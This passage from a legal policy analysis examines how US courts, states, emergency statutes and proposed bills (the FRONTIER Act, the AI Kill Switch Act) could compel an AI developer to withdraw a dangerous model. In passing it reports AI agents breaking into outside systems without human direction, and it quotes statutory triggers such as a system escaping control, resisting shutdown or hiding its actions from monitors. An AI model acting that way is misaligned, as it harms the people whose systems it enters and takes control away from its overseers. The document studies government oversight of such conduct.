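An order about how the company builds or tests its models is harder to confine to one state. If a judge barred OpenAI from developing new models without outside approval, as Florida requested, customers everywhere would have to wait for new ones. A company ordered to redesign its chatbot in one state may also find it cheaper to change it nationwide than to maintain two versions.

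California has the strongest position because many leading developers have their headquarters there. A California judge could order a company to stop conduct inside the state, such as releasing models from its San Francisco office, even though that would affect users in Ohio. In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the affected farmers were in other states. But states may not punish companies for conduct that is lawful where it occurs and does not harm the state's residents, so the company would ask the judge to limit any order to California.

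Private groups can also sue in California's courts. In November 2026, four nonprofit organizations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies for an injunction, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They cited incidents in which models attacked or entered outside computer systems without human direction. The nonprofits would first have to show that the companies' conduct had cost them money or property. If they succeeded, one state judge could set conditions for most of the leading American developers at once, unless Congress overrode the state law.

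### The test case in court

In the hypothetical case of the model that helps with cyberattacks, the Justice Department could file suit on Saturday morning and ask for a temporary restraining order. An injunction would bind an American company with no foreign links and could cover users everywhere. The judge could act within hours, as the judge in the Pentagon Papers case did. But the department would have to rely on *Debs*, or on the fraud statute if it had evidence that the company was knowingly helping swindlers. As in an FTC suit, the judge would probably want a hearing first.

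A state would have even more trouble that weekend. Its lawyers might never have seen the federal government's tests, and they could not use classified results without federal permission. They would be more useful in the following months, when they could demand documents and seek lasting changes.

The states are well placed to act against the chatbot that encourages self-harm, for the same reasons as the FTC. But a state that wanted fast action would have to request a temporary injunction with its first filing, whereas Florida waited almost four months after filing its complaint to request one.

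For the open-weight model, an injunction could stop the developer from distributing more copies, and the government could add the hosting websites as defendants. The developer would have a better free-speech argument than the developer of a hosted model, because it is publishing something. Copies are also already in circulation, and the same problem ended the government's case against *The Progressive*.

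## Declaring a national emergency

A president who does not want to wait for a judge can declare a national emergency with one signature. The declaration makes available specific powers that Congress has granted in various other statutes, not a general power to deal with the danger, so an order to withdraw a model has to fit the wording of one of those statutes.

Two emergency statutes might apply to an AI developer. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) covers dealings that involve foreigners, and section 706 of the Communications Act lets the president close communications facilities. Lawyers usually discuss a third statute, the Defense Production Act, alongside these two, although the president can use its main powers without declaring an emergency. It lets the government direct private industry for national defense.

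### How an emergency begins and ends

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 sets out a procedure for declaring an emergency but does not define one. The president signs a proclamation or executive order, sends it to Congress and publishes it in the Federal Register. Before using any emergency power, the president must also name the statutes the government will use. The president can sign these documents in a single evening.

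An emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it by publishing a notice and sending it to Congress. The president can also end it early. Congress could originally end an emergency by a vote of both houses, but the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot bypass the president in this way. Congress now has to pass a joint resolution, which the president can veto. In 2019, Congress voted twice to end the emergency President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, and Trump vetoed both resolutions.

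National emergencies tend to last a long time. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), a Supreme Court case about tariffs, Chief Justice John Roberts noted that dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in effect. The oldest dates from the Iranian hostage crisis, more than four decades ago.

Judges rarely ask whether an emergency is real. In the tariff case, the government argued that courts have no power to review a declaration, and the justices decided the case without settling that question. A developer would have a better chance arguing that the statute the president cited does not authorize the order.

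### What IEEPA requires

Congress passed IEEPA in 1977, and presidents use it more than any other emergency statute. By 2024 it had been the only or main basis for 65 of the 71 emergencies declared under the National Emergencies Act, according to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*.

To use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or in substantial part from outside the United States. The president can then block, regulate or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest". A person who deliberately violates an order under the act can go to prison for up to 20 years.

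An American model that runs on American computers does not look like a foreign threat, so the government would say that the threat comes from the foreign hackers who will use it. The government might not need a new declaration, because President Barack Obama declared an emergency in April 2015 over cyberattacks by people located substantially abroad, and later presidents have renewed it. But IEEPA requires a new declaration for each new threat, so the company could argue that a flaw in an American product is a different threat from the one Obama described.

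The requirement of a foreign interest is easy to meet if the order covers only foreign customers, because a subscription is a contract and a customer in France, for example, has an interest in it. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* suggests that the government could require American developers to pass safety evaluations before they sell subscriptions abroad.

To use the export rules against Anthropic, Commerce had to treat the model as controlled technology and a foreigner's use of it as an export. IEEPA covers transactions, so the government could avoid both arguments. But an IEEPA order would still leave most American users with access.

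### Using foreign shareholders or customers to reach Americans

To cut off Americans as well, the government would have to argue that the model itself is property in which foreigners have an interest. It could point to the company's foreign shareholders, or to foreign subscribers who have paid to use the model. If either argument worked, the president could prohibit anyone, including Americans, from using it.

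Courts have read "any interest" broadly. In December 2001 the Treasury Department froze the assets of the Global Relief Foundation, an Illinois charity that it suspected of financing terrorism. The charity argued that IEEPA did not apply because an American corporation owned the assets. A federal appeals court disagreed in 2002, reasoning that IEEPA's reach depended on who would benefit from the property. In 2003 another appeals court upheld a similar freeze against the Holy Land Foundation, a Texas charity.

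Since 2001 the president has also been able to block property while an investigation continues. With only preliminary test results, the government could therefore try to freeze the model and finish testing later.

These cases show that IEEPA can shut down an American organization, but the charities had raised money to send abroad. A person in France who pays $20 for a month of access to a model has no claim to its weights. Foreign shareholders are not a much better basis, because they own shares in the company, not its property, as the Supreme Court stressed in *Dole Food v. Patrickson* (2003). The Treasury Department also generally treats a company as blocked under its sanctions only if sanctioned people own at least half of it.

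The bigger problem is that this argument would cover almost every large American company, since nearly all of them have a foreign customer or shareholder. The president could close a supermarket chain or a newspaper after declaring a suitable emergency. Congress would have had little reason to require a foreign interest if nearly every large company met that requirement.

The company could also raise the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches and seizures. In 2009 a federal judge in Ohio ruled that the government should have obtained a warrant before freezing the assets of KindHearts, another American charity, during an investigation.

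### The exemption for informational materials

IEEPA does not let the president restrict imports or exports of "information or informational materials", even indirectly. Congress added this exemption in 1988 to protect trade in books, films and similar works, and broadened it in 1994 to cover every format and means of transmission. A separate exemption protects personal communications that do not transfer anything of value.

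These exemptions defeated the first attempt to ban TikTok. On August 6, 2020, Trump used IEEPA to order restrictions on the app. On September 27, a few hours before a ban on new downloads was due to start, Judge Carl Nichols in Washington blocked it. Nichols found that the government was probably restricting informational materials and personal communications, at least indirectly. A judge in Pennsylvania reached a similar conclusion about informational materials a month later, in a case brought by TikTok creators. The government did not get a TikTok ban that survived in court until Congress passed a new law in 2024.

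An AI developer would argue that a model's answers are information, just as TikTok's videos are. The government could reply that the answers do not exist until a customer asks for them. Treasury's sanctions rules already exclude material that is not fully created at the time of the transaction from the exemption for information. The government would have an even stronger argument about an AI agent that breaks into a computer network, because the agent does more than inform its user.

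The exemption protects only imports and exports, so it would not directly cover an American who uses the model in the United States. But the government needs some foreign link to restrict that use. If the link is the company's foreign customers, the order looks more like a ban on exporting information to them.

### The Supreme Court's tariff ruling

In 2025 Trump used IEEPA to impose tariffs on goods from nearly every country. The government relied on the words "regulate" and "importation", which are 16 words apart in a long list of powers. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the statute does not authorize tariffs.

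The six justices in the majority agreed that a power to regulate does not normally include a power to tax. When Congress wants to allow tariffs, it says so explicitly and usually limits their size or duration. The majority also found it significant that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in almost 50 years.

Roberts and Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear permission from Congress before they accept that the executive branch has an extraordinary power of great economic or political importance. Roberts cited earlier cases in which the Court had refused to find such powers in general wording, including the power to cancel $430 billion in student debt and the power to impose a vaccine mandate on 84 million workers. The government asked for an exception for emergency statutes, but Roberts rejected it, quoting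 Justice Robert Jackson's warning in the steel seizure case that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies."

This part of the opinion had only three votes, so it does not bind lower courts. Justices Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought ordinary methods of reading a statute were enough. The three dissenters would have upheld the tariffs.

The ruling is less helpful to an AI developer than it first appears. IEEPA does not mention tariffs, but it does let the president "prohibit" transactions. The majority gave "prohibiting transactions" as an example of what the statute allows and said the statute covers "domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce." The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, whereas presidents have some foreign affairs powers of their own. Withdrawing one model would also affect much less of the economy than worldwide tariffs.

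But the ruling weakens the argument about foreign shareholders and customers. The government would again be relying on a few general words to claim a power that no president has used, this time to close an American company's domestic business. The three justices who relied on the major questions doctrine would ask for clear permission from Congress. Kagan and her two colleagues would probably ask whether Congress usually gives away so much power in this way. An order limited to foreign customers could survive both approaches, unless the exemption for information defeats it, but an order that also covered Americans probably would not.

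The case also shows how long a doubtful emergency order can last. Trump imposed the first tariffs in February 2025, and importers were still paying them when the Court ruled a year later.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. Title I lets the president put defense orders ahead of a private company's other work, require the company to accept such orders, and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as necessary for national defense. The Act does not require a foreign interest, so it can bind a purely American company. Presidents have delegated these powers to several departments, including Commerce.

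The Defense Production Act is an unreliable basis for a long suspension because it has an expiry date. It lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. In December 2025 Congress moved the expiry date from January 30 to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap spending law then moved it to December 11, according to a draft of part of the law, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* gives September 2 as the date Trump signed the law.

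As of December 5, 2026, the Act is therefore in force, but it will lapse in less than a week unless Congress renews it. The administration has kept using it. In June, Trump used the Act to rebuild weapons stocks after the war with Iran, according to The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026). In October, the administration planned to use it to fund more fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*.

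### The threat to use the Act against Anthropic

During its contract dispute with Anthropic in February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Act to get the company's technology without its agreement, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). The Pentagon did not carry out the threat, so no court decided whether the Act would have allowed it to do so.

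In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) argued that the strength of the government's case depended on what the Pentagon demanded. If it had demanded the existing Claude model without the limits in Anthropic's contract, the government would have called this the same product on different terms, and the broad wording of the allocation power gave it a reasonable argument. If it had demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude without its safeguards, the company could have said that this was a new product, and Commerce's rules normally let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply.

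Governments usually use the Act to get more of a product, as the Pentagon was trying to do with Anthropic's. An official who wanted a model taken offline would be using it to cut off supply. Senator Elizabeth Warren criticized even the Pentagon's threat, saying that Congress had passed the Act to "mobilize the country's economic and industrial resources" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026)).

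### Keeping computing power from a model

The government could try to use the allocation power to take away the computers that run the model. A large hosted model needs thousands of specialized chips in data centers. An order could require the cloud companies to reserve that capacity for defense work instead of supplying it to the developer. If the developer owned its data centers, the order could require it to use them for something else.

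The Act and its regulations offer some support for this. The Act's definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure, such as power grids, from physical or cyber threats. Official guidance lists cyberattacks among the dangers that agencies can use Title I to address. Commerce's regulations describe a type of allocation order, called a directive, that can prohibit a company from using particular services or facilities.

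The government used this power to restrict trade in April 2020, when the Federal Emergency Management Agency barred companies from exporting certain masks and medical gloves without its approval. This is a useful precedent because the agency restricted what private companies could do with their own goods.

The main objection is that the Act concerns production and supply. Mehra (2025) reviewed the Act's text and history in *Executive Orders on AI* and concluded that its purpose is to make essential goods available when the country needs them. The mask order fits that purpose because the agency restricted exports to save scarce supplies for American hospitals. An order denying computers to a dangerous model would not be meant to relieve a shortage of computers.

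Mehra was criticizing President Joe Biden's use of the Act to make AI developers report their safety tests. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* considers it legally dubious to argue that the Act covers production but not restriction. But Biden relied on a separate power to collect information, and the argument is much stronger against a withdrawal because the allocation power has its own limits. Before using it to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense. Under Commerce's rules, allocation orders should also spread the burden fairly among suppliers, and an order against one model would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

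The government might claim it needed the chips for defense work. If officials had spent the previous day trying to get the model withdrawn for safety reasons, a judge could easily see this as a pretext. Congress has also narrowed the Act over time. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, in 1953 it let the power to requisition property expire, along with powers over wages, prices and labor disputes.

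Rozenshtein thinks the major questions doctrine would make the Act harder to use as demands go further beyond buying existing products. The Act grants the allocation power explicitly, so the government would have a stronger textual argument than it had in the tariff case. But banning a product under a power to distribute scarce goods would still be a large step.

An allocation order would require cloud companies to identify the right workloads, change customers' contracts and possibly leave expensive chips idle. The law firm Haynes Boone explains that the Act protects them from damages claims that result from obeying a valid order. Deliberately disobeying an order is a crime, but the maximum penalties are a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. A large company might risk those penalties while it went to court, though its executives would probably prefer to comply and sue at once. Charlie Bullock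 of the Institute for Law & AI expected Anthropic to respond that way if the Pentagon had carried out its threat.

The Act could be more useful for voluntary action. Another section lets competitors make agreements for national defense and gives them a defense against antitrust lawsuits. Developers and cloud companies could use it to agree in advance on how they would stop serving a dangerous model. The government must first follow a formal process and approve the agreement, so officials could not set one up over a weekend.

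### Closing communications facilities

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. 606) gives the president two powers to close equipment, each with a different trigger.

During war or any other proclaimed national emergency, the president can shut down radio stations and any device that emits radio waves and is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles." Congress extended this power to such devices in 1951 because it feared that enemy bombers would use American signals to find their targets. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* suggests that the definition might cover most computers and servers, since they emit some radiation. But few people would think of a server as a navigational aid, and a judge probably would not either.

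The power over wire communication fits a hosted model better. If the president proclaims a war or a threat of war, the government can close "any facility or station for wire communication" or take control of it. The Act's definition of wire communication covers signals sent by cable, along with the facilities and services that help carry them. Users reach a hosted model through cables that run into data centers, so the government could argue that a data center is a wire communication facility.

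The company would answer that a data center mainly stores and processes information, while the cables outside carry it. A judge could accept either side's description. The company would have a stronger argument that the emergency power had not been triggered, because a dangerous product is not a threat of war. The government would need evidence that another country was preparing a serious attack, and it would still have to explain why it was shutting down an American company's computers.

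On December 10, 1941, three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, President Franklin Roosevelt used the radio power to let a government board take over or close radio stations. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* incorrectly reports that presidents have never used this power. Congress added the wire power in January 1942, and Roosevelt issued a similar order for wire facilities that March. No president appears to have used either power to shut down a computer service.

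Senators Joe Lieberman and Susan Collins argued in 2010 that section 706 already gave the president too much power over the internet. Their bill proposed a more limited emergency power, which critics called an "internet kill switch", but Congress did not pass the bill.

The greatest practical problem with section 706 is that it applies to equipment. One model may run in dozens of data centers, each of which may also hold hospital records, payroll systems and websites that have nothing to do with AI. Closing the data centers would shut these down too. The company could also move the model to other data centers while officials were still finding out which ones to close.

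The government could limit the damage by taking control of the facilities and switching off only the model. The statute allows this if the owners receive fair compensation. But officials would need the cloud companies' engineers to run the facilities, and if those engineers were willing to help, asking the companies to switch off the model might have achieved the same result.

### The weekend case under emergency powers

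In the invented case, the hosted model that helps with cyberattacks has 40 million users, including 15 million abroad and 2 million foreign persons in the United States. The president could sign an order under any of the three statutes on Friday night. The table shows what each order could do by Sunday if the companies obeyed it.

| Order | What the president must find | Users who would lose the model | Likely damage beyond those users |
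|---|---|---|---|
| IEEPA, foreign customers only | An emergency over a threat that comes substantially from abroad | Up to 17 million | Foreign businesses lose products that depend on the model |
| IEEPA, all customers | The same, plus a foreign interest in the model itself | 40 million | American businesses lose those products too |
| Defense Production Act | A need to allocate computing capacity for national defense | 40 million, if no other computers are available | Cloud companies have to rearrange other customers' work |
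| Section 706, wire facilities | A war or threat of war | 40 million, if the government finds every site | Unrelated services in the same buildings stop |

The narrow IEEPA order is the easiest to defend. Foreign cyberattacks fit IEEPA's trigger, and the government could use the emergency Obama declared in 2015. But the company would have to identify its foreign users. If it couldn't do that by Saturday, it might switch off the model for everyone, as Anthropic did in June. The order would then have a wider effect than the president could legally require.

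The president could then add the cloud companies to the order, since they also have contracts with foreign customers. This would be worth doing if the developer seemed likely to resist. The developer would probably go to court on Saturday and rely on the exemption for information. Nichols blocked the TikTok ban before it took effect, but Trump had announced it seven weeks earlier. A judge with only a few hours might leave the model offline while waiting for fuller arguments.

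None of the three statutes fits the chatbot that encourages self-harm, because the danger does not come from abroad or from a threat of war. The government could try to argue that suicide prevention is part of national defense, since the Defense Production Act's definition of critical infrastructure mentions public health. But that definition concerns the loss of systems the whole country needs, and the chatbot is not attacking any such system.

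For the open-weight model, an IEEPA order could tell the developer and American hosting sites not to send the weights abroad. The developer would have a good argument that the weights are informational materials, since it has published them as a finished file that anyone can study. The Defense Production Act might keep the model off large cloud services. Neither statute would help with the 200,000 copies already downloaded, and using section 706 against a program that people run on their own computers would be absurdly broad.

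### Why an available power may still be a bad choice

Emergency statutes give presidents a lot of discretion, so government lawyers can usually find a legal argument for an order. Few executives will risk prison by defying the order, even if that argument is weak.

The statutes also do little to keep an order in proportion to the danger. Unlike the law on excluding suppliers from national security systems, IEEPA does not require a finding that milder measures are unavailable. The president could suspend a whole model without explaining why blocking certain requests would not be enough, and could renew the emergency every year even after the company had fixed the flaw.

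A president could set stricter limits on the order. It could describe the dangerous behavior, expire after two weeks, and end sooner if government testers could no longer get past the company's new safeguards. These limits would make the order easier to defend in court and less harmful to customers, but they would not give the president a legal basis for cutting off the 23 million citizens and permanent residents who use the model in the United States.

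## Writing a withdrawal power into law

Congress could authorize officials to order an American company to stop serving a model to everyone, including Americans. The emergency statutes don't give them that power. Members of both parties have written bills that would grant it, but none had become law by December 5, 2026. The sponsors agree that a government official should be able to stop a dangerous model, but they disagree about who should decide, how dangerous a model must be, and when a judge should get involved.

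### The bills and where they stand

The FRONTIER Act sets out an emergency power in the most detail. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It replaced the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages that had drawn heavy criticism for overriding state laws, as the Foundation for American Innovation explains. In August, cosponsor Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models, which he wanted because OpenAI's agents had just broken into Hugging Face (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over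 the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

Trahan has since released a revised FRONTIER Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that she is still talking to Obernolte but that he has not formally joined the new bill. The revised version still lets the government block dangerous models. It no longer overrides stronger state laws, and it sets no binding federal safety standards.

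Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the original FRONTIER Act. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. It would also let the government order developers to do so.

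Members of Congress put forward two broader proposals in late 2026. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19, and a discussion draft soon followed. Maloy, of Utah, is the act's only Republican backer. On December 3, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act, which would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

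Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would bar developers from deploying an advanced AI system unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing program, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day for violations. The ban depends on taking part, so a developer that cooperated could apparently keep serving a model that did badly in the tests. A year later, the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). A separate group of Senate negotiators was drafting a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

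Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will have to be reintroduced. Hashim and colleagues note that Democrats will take control in January. The president could still veto a bill they passed.

### Who gives the order

The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives the decision to the secretary of commerce, who must consult a new under secretary for AI security but can act without that official's agreement. The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act also rely on the Commerce Department. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) gives the decision to the secretary of homeland security. That secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

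A cabinet secretary can sign an order overnight. But the president can fire the secretary, so a president who wanted to punish a developer could pressure the person deciding whether its model was dangerous.

Anthropic has proposed leaving the decision to a judge. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that under this draft, Commerce would have to ask a federal court to block a model, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators. This would protect developers much better against a hostile administration, but it would bring back the delay that made injunction suits unattractive in an emergency.

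Whoever decides on a withdrawal will need people who can test models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that a proposed check on models before release would bind only as far as CAISI, Commerce's AI testing center, has the staff and tools to run it. It added that with only about five leading developers, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones. The SAFE AI Act similarly places government evaluators inside the companies, while the revised FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act rely on independent organizations. Government evaluators who already knew a model could advise on an emergency order within hours, whereas an agency that had never tested it would have to start from nothing.

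### How much danger is enough

The main difference between the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act is that the first requires a risk of disaster before an official can act, while the second requires an incident that has already happened.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary must find an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of these things:

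- helping someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, if the help is "not publicly available";
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaping the control of its developer or user.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", so a risk that exists now qualifies even if nobody expects an attack this week. A developer would probably argue that this reading leaves the word "imminent" with almost no meaning.

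The AI Kill Switch Act allows an order only after the secretary determines that a "covered incident" has occurred outside structured testing. One kind of covered incident is unintended conduct by a system that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The other kinds, which require no damage, include a system interfering with a lawful instruction to shut it down, hiding its abilities or actions from a monitoring system, or pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

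Requiring a past incident gives officials firmer evidence and makes it harder to order a withdrawal on a guess. But officials who discover a dangerous ability before anyone has used it may have to wait for an incident. The bill is inconsistent on this point. Its rules on the shutdown tools a company must maintain refer to a "credible risk of a covered incident", but its section on orders requires the incident itself.

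The bills also cover different companies. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, saying that the FRONTIER Act focuses on a handful of companies. That is true of its heaviest reporting duties, but its emergency power has no minimum revenue and covers anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The Kill Switch Act covers systems that would cost more than $100 million to train at market prices, and only if the company earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. A new company with a powerful model and few customers could therefore fall outside that act.

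### Evidence and a chance to fix the fault

The FRONTIER Act deals with weak early evidence by splitting the order into two stages. The secretary can issue a provisional order on a "preliminary determination" of the risk, without a technical assessment. A final order needs a written finding that states the facts behind it. If Commerce has published methods for testing this kind of danger, it must apply them before making that finding. Section 8, which contains the emergency power, does not require the department to publish any methods, so a secretary who published none would have one fewer requirement to meet before issuing a final order.

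Before a provisional order, the company normally gets notice, a chance to respond and "an opportunity to cure", meaning to fix the problem. The secretary can skip this if the danger is too urgent, but has to explain why in writing and give the company the opportunity promptly afterward. The bill does not say how long the company should get, so a deadline of 90 minutes, like the one Anthropic described in June, could count. A drafter could prevent that by setting a minimum of, say, 24 hours unless the secretary certifies that even this delay would be dangerous.

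Outside evaluators would provide some of the evidence. Under the July FRONTIER Act, licensed organizations assess the largest developers and must tell the secretary within 72 hours if they conclude that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft has a similar 72-hour rule, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), but its evaluators would only have to register with Commerce. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI objected that without licensing, auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits, as Hashim reports. Evaluators chosen for their leniency would be unlikely to report a customer's best-selling product to the government.

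The Kill Switch Act does not require notice before an order. It also sets no standard of proof, but because it requires that an incident has occurred, officials would usually be able to cite a specific event.

### Partial orders, cloud companies and copied models

Both July bills allow measures short of withdrawal. The FRONTIER Act lets the secretary restrict a model for particular users, purposes or channels. It also allows orders that apply only while a specified safeguard is missing, so a company could bring its model back by adding it. But the bill does not require the secretary to choose the mildest measure that would work, and it expressly allows an order even if the company could have fixed the problem.

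The AI Kill Switch Act requires action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. When the department writes its rules on shutdown tools, it must consider requiring a range of measures, including slowing the model, disabling a capability and moving users to an earlier version. This would be useful because a company that has built and tested these tools can offer officials something narrower than a shutdown. After receiving an order, the company would have to tell users how it might affect them, preserve the model's weights and records, and confirm its compliance to the department, which would then have to check.

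FRONTIER covers cloud resellers better than the Kill Switch Act does. A FRONTIER order binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone else who knows about the order and acts with the developer in the prohibited activity. A cloud company that kept serving the model after receiving a copy of the order would probably violate it too. The Kill Switch Act has no such clause. A large reseller might itself count as a covered company under that act, since it operates the model and sells access to it, but the department would need to address an order to the reseller.

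Unless the secretary decides otherwise, a FRONTIER order also covers versions of the banned model that the developer has fine-tuned or compressed, and later models that the developer trains substantially on the banned model's answers. Without this clause, a company could make a small change to the model, rename it and put it back online the next day.

### How long an order lasts and who reviews it

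A provisional FRONTIER order takes effect as soon as the company receives it and lasts no more than 45 days. The company has 10 days to request a hearing, and Commerce has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. If a company waited until day 10 and Commerce used all 30 days, the decision would come on day 40, leaving the secretary five days to issue a final order before the provisional one expired. If the company asked on the first day, it could get a decision by day 30, and the provisional order would end a week later unless a final order replaced it.

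A final order lasts 90 days, so a company could lose a model for 135 days before Commerce had to make a new finding. The secretary can renew the order for 90 days at a time, any number of times. The company can ask at any point for an order to be canceled, and the secretary must answer within 14 days. The secretary must cancel the order if the danger has passed or the company has met the order's conditions.

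The Kill Switch Act sets no expiry date. The company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and if the department doesn't answer within five days, the request fails automatically. The company's obligations continue in the meantime.

| | FRONTIER Act (July version) | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of commerce | Secretary of homeland security |
| Trigger | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | An incident that has occurred, such as one with 10 deaths or $100 million in damage |
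| Harmless incidents | Covered if the risk is large enough | Covered if the system resisted shutdown, hid its actions or pursued an unintended goal |
| Notice before the order | Yes, unless the danger is too urgent | None required |
| Duration | 45 days provisional, then 90 days final, renewable | No limit stated |
| Review by the agency | Request within 10 days, decision within 30 | Petition within 48 hours, decision within five days |
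| Review by a court | After a final order | Petition within 60 days of the order |
| Penalty for disobeying | Up to $10 million a day, and up to 10 years in prison if willful | Up to $20 million a day |

The longer appeal in FRONTIER gives the company stronger rights. Commerce has to show the company all the information it relied on and prove that adequate evidence supports the order. The bill makes no exception for classified information, so officials relying on secret tests would have to find a way to share them. But the secretary can choose the hearing officer, so the company would be appealing to the same department that shut down its model.

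Judicial review is the weakest part of FRONTIER. No court may review a provisional order before a final one exists, unless the claim is that the law itself or the secretary's authority under it is unconstitutional. If a provisional order expires without a final order, the text appears to give courts no way to decide whether the facts justified the provisional one. A company alleging that the secretary acted out of political revenge would have to show that its claim falls within that exception, or persuade a judge that Congress had not clearly barred such constitutional claims.

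Once an order is final, the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., must act quickly and can strike the order down if it is arbitrary. Export-control law does not allow a challenge on that ground. A company that received a Kill Switch order could challenge it immediately in the federal appeals court in Washington.

### The price of disobeying

A fine works only if it costs a company more than obeying would. Anthropic had $17 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day, according to its securities filing. The Kill Switch Act's maximum penalty of $20 million a day would be about 11 percent of that daily revenue, and FRONTIER's $10 million would be about 5 percent.

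Suppose one model brought in 30 percent of the company's revenue, or about $55 million a day. If the company defied a Kill Switch order and paid the maximum fine, it would still collect about $35 million a day from that model, before the cost of running it. But if customers would switch to its older models, the company would lose much less by obeying, and defiance would make little sense. The same fine would ruin a smaller developer. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for the Kill Switch Act, takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the daily fine would be more than 14 times its daily revenue.

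Drafters could solve this by setting the maximum fine as a share of revenue, as some competition and privacy laws do. FRONTIER instead allows prison terms of up to 10 years for executives who willfully violate an order, a risk few would accept to protect a quarter's revenue. It also requires a judge to order compliance once the government shows a violation. The AI Kill Switch Act includes no criminal penalty, and the department has to offer a hearing before it imposes a fine, but the attorney general can also ask a court for an order.

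### Whether other powers would survive

A new power could add to the existing ones or replace them. The July FRONTIER Act would make Section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other action on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. Under the Act, Commerce could not repeat the June order if it openly gave the same reason.

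An official could try to avoid the clause by citing a reason other than catastrophic risk. Commerce's June letter relied partly on the risk that foreign military intelligence services would get the model, which the government could call a separate concern about who receives American technology. Because the clause covers actions that rest "in whole or in substantial part" on catastrophic risk, a company could try to prove the real motive with emails and public statements, though that would take time. A drafter could close this gap by stating that no export-control order may suspend domestic access to a model, whatever reason officials give.

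The Kill Switch Act does not displace other federal powers, so officials could still use an export-control letter instead of a Kill Switch order. They might well prefer the letter because, unlike the order, it does not require a past incident.

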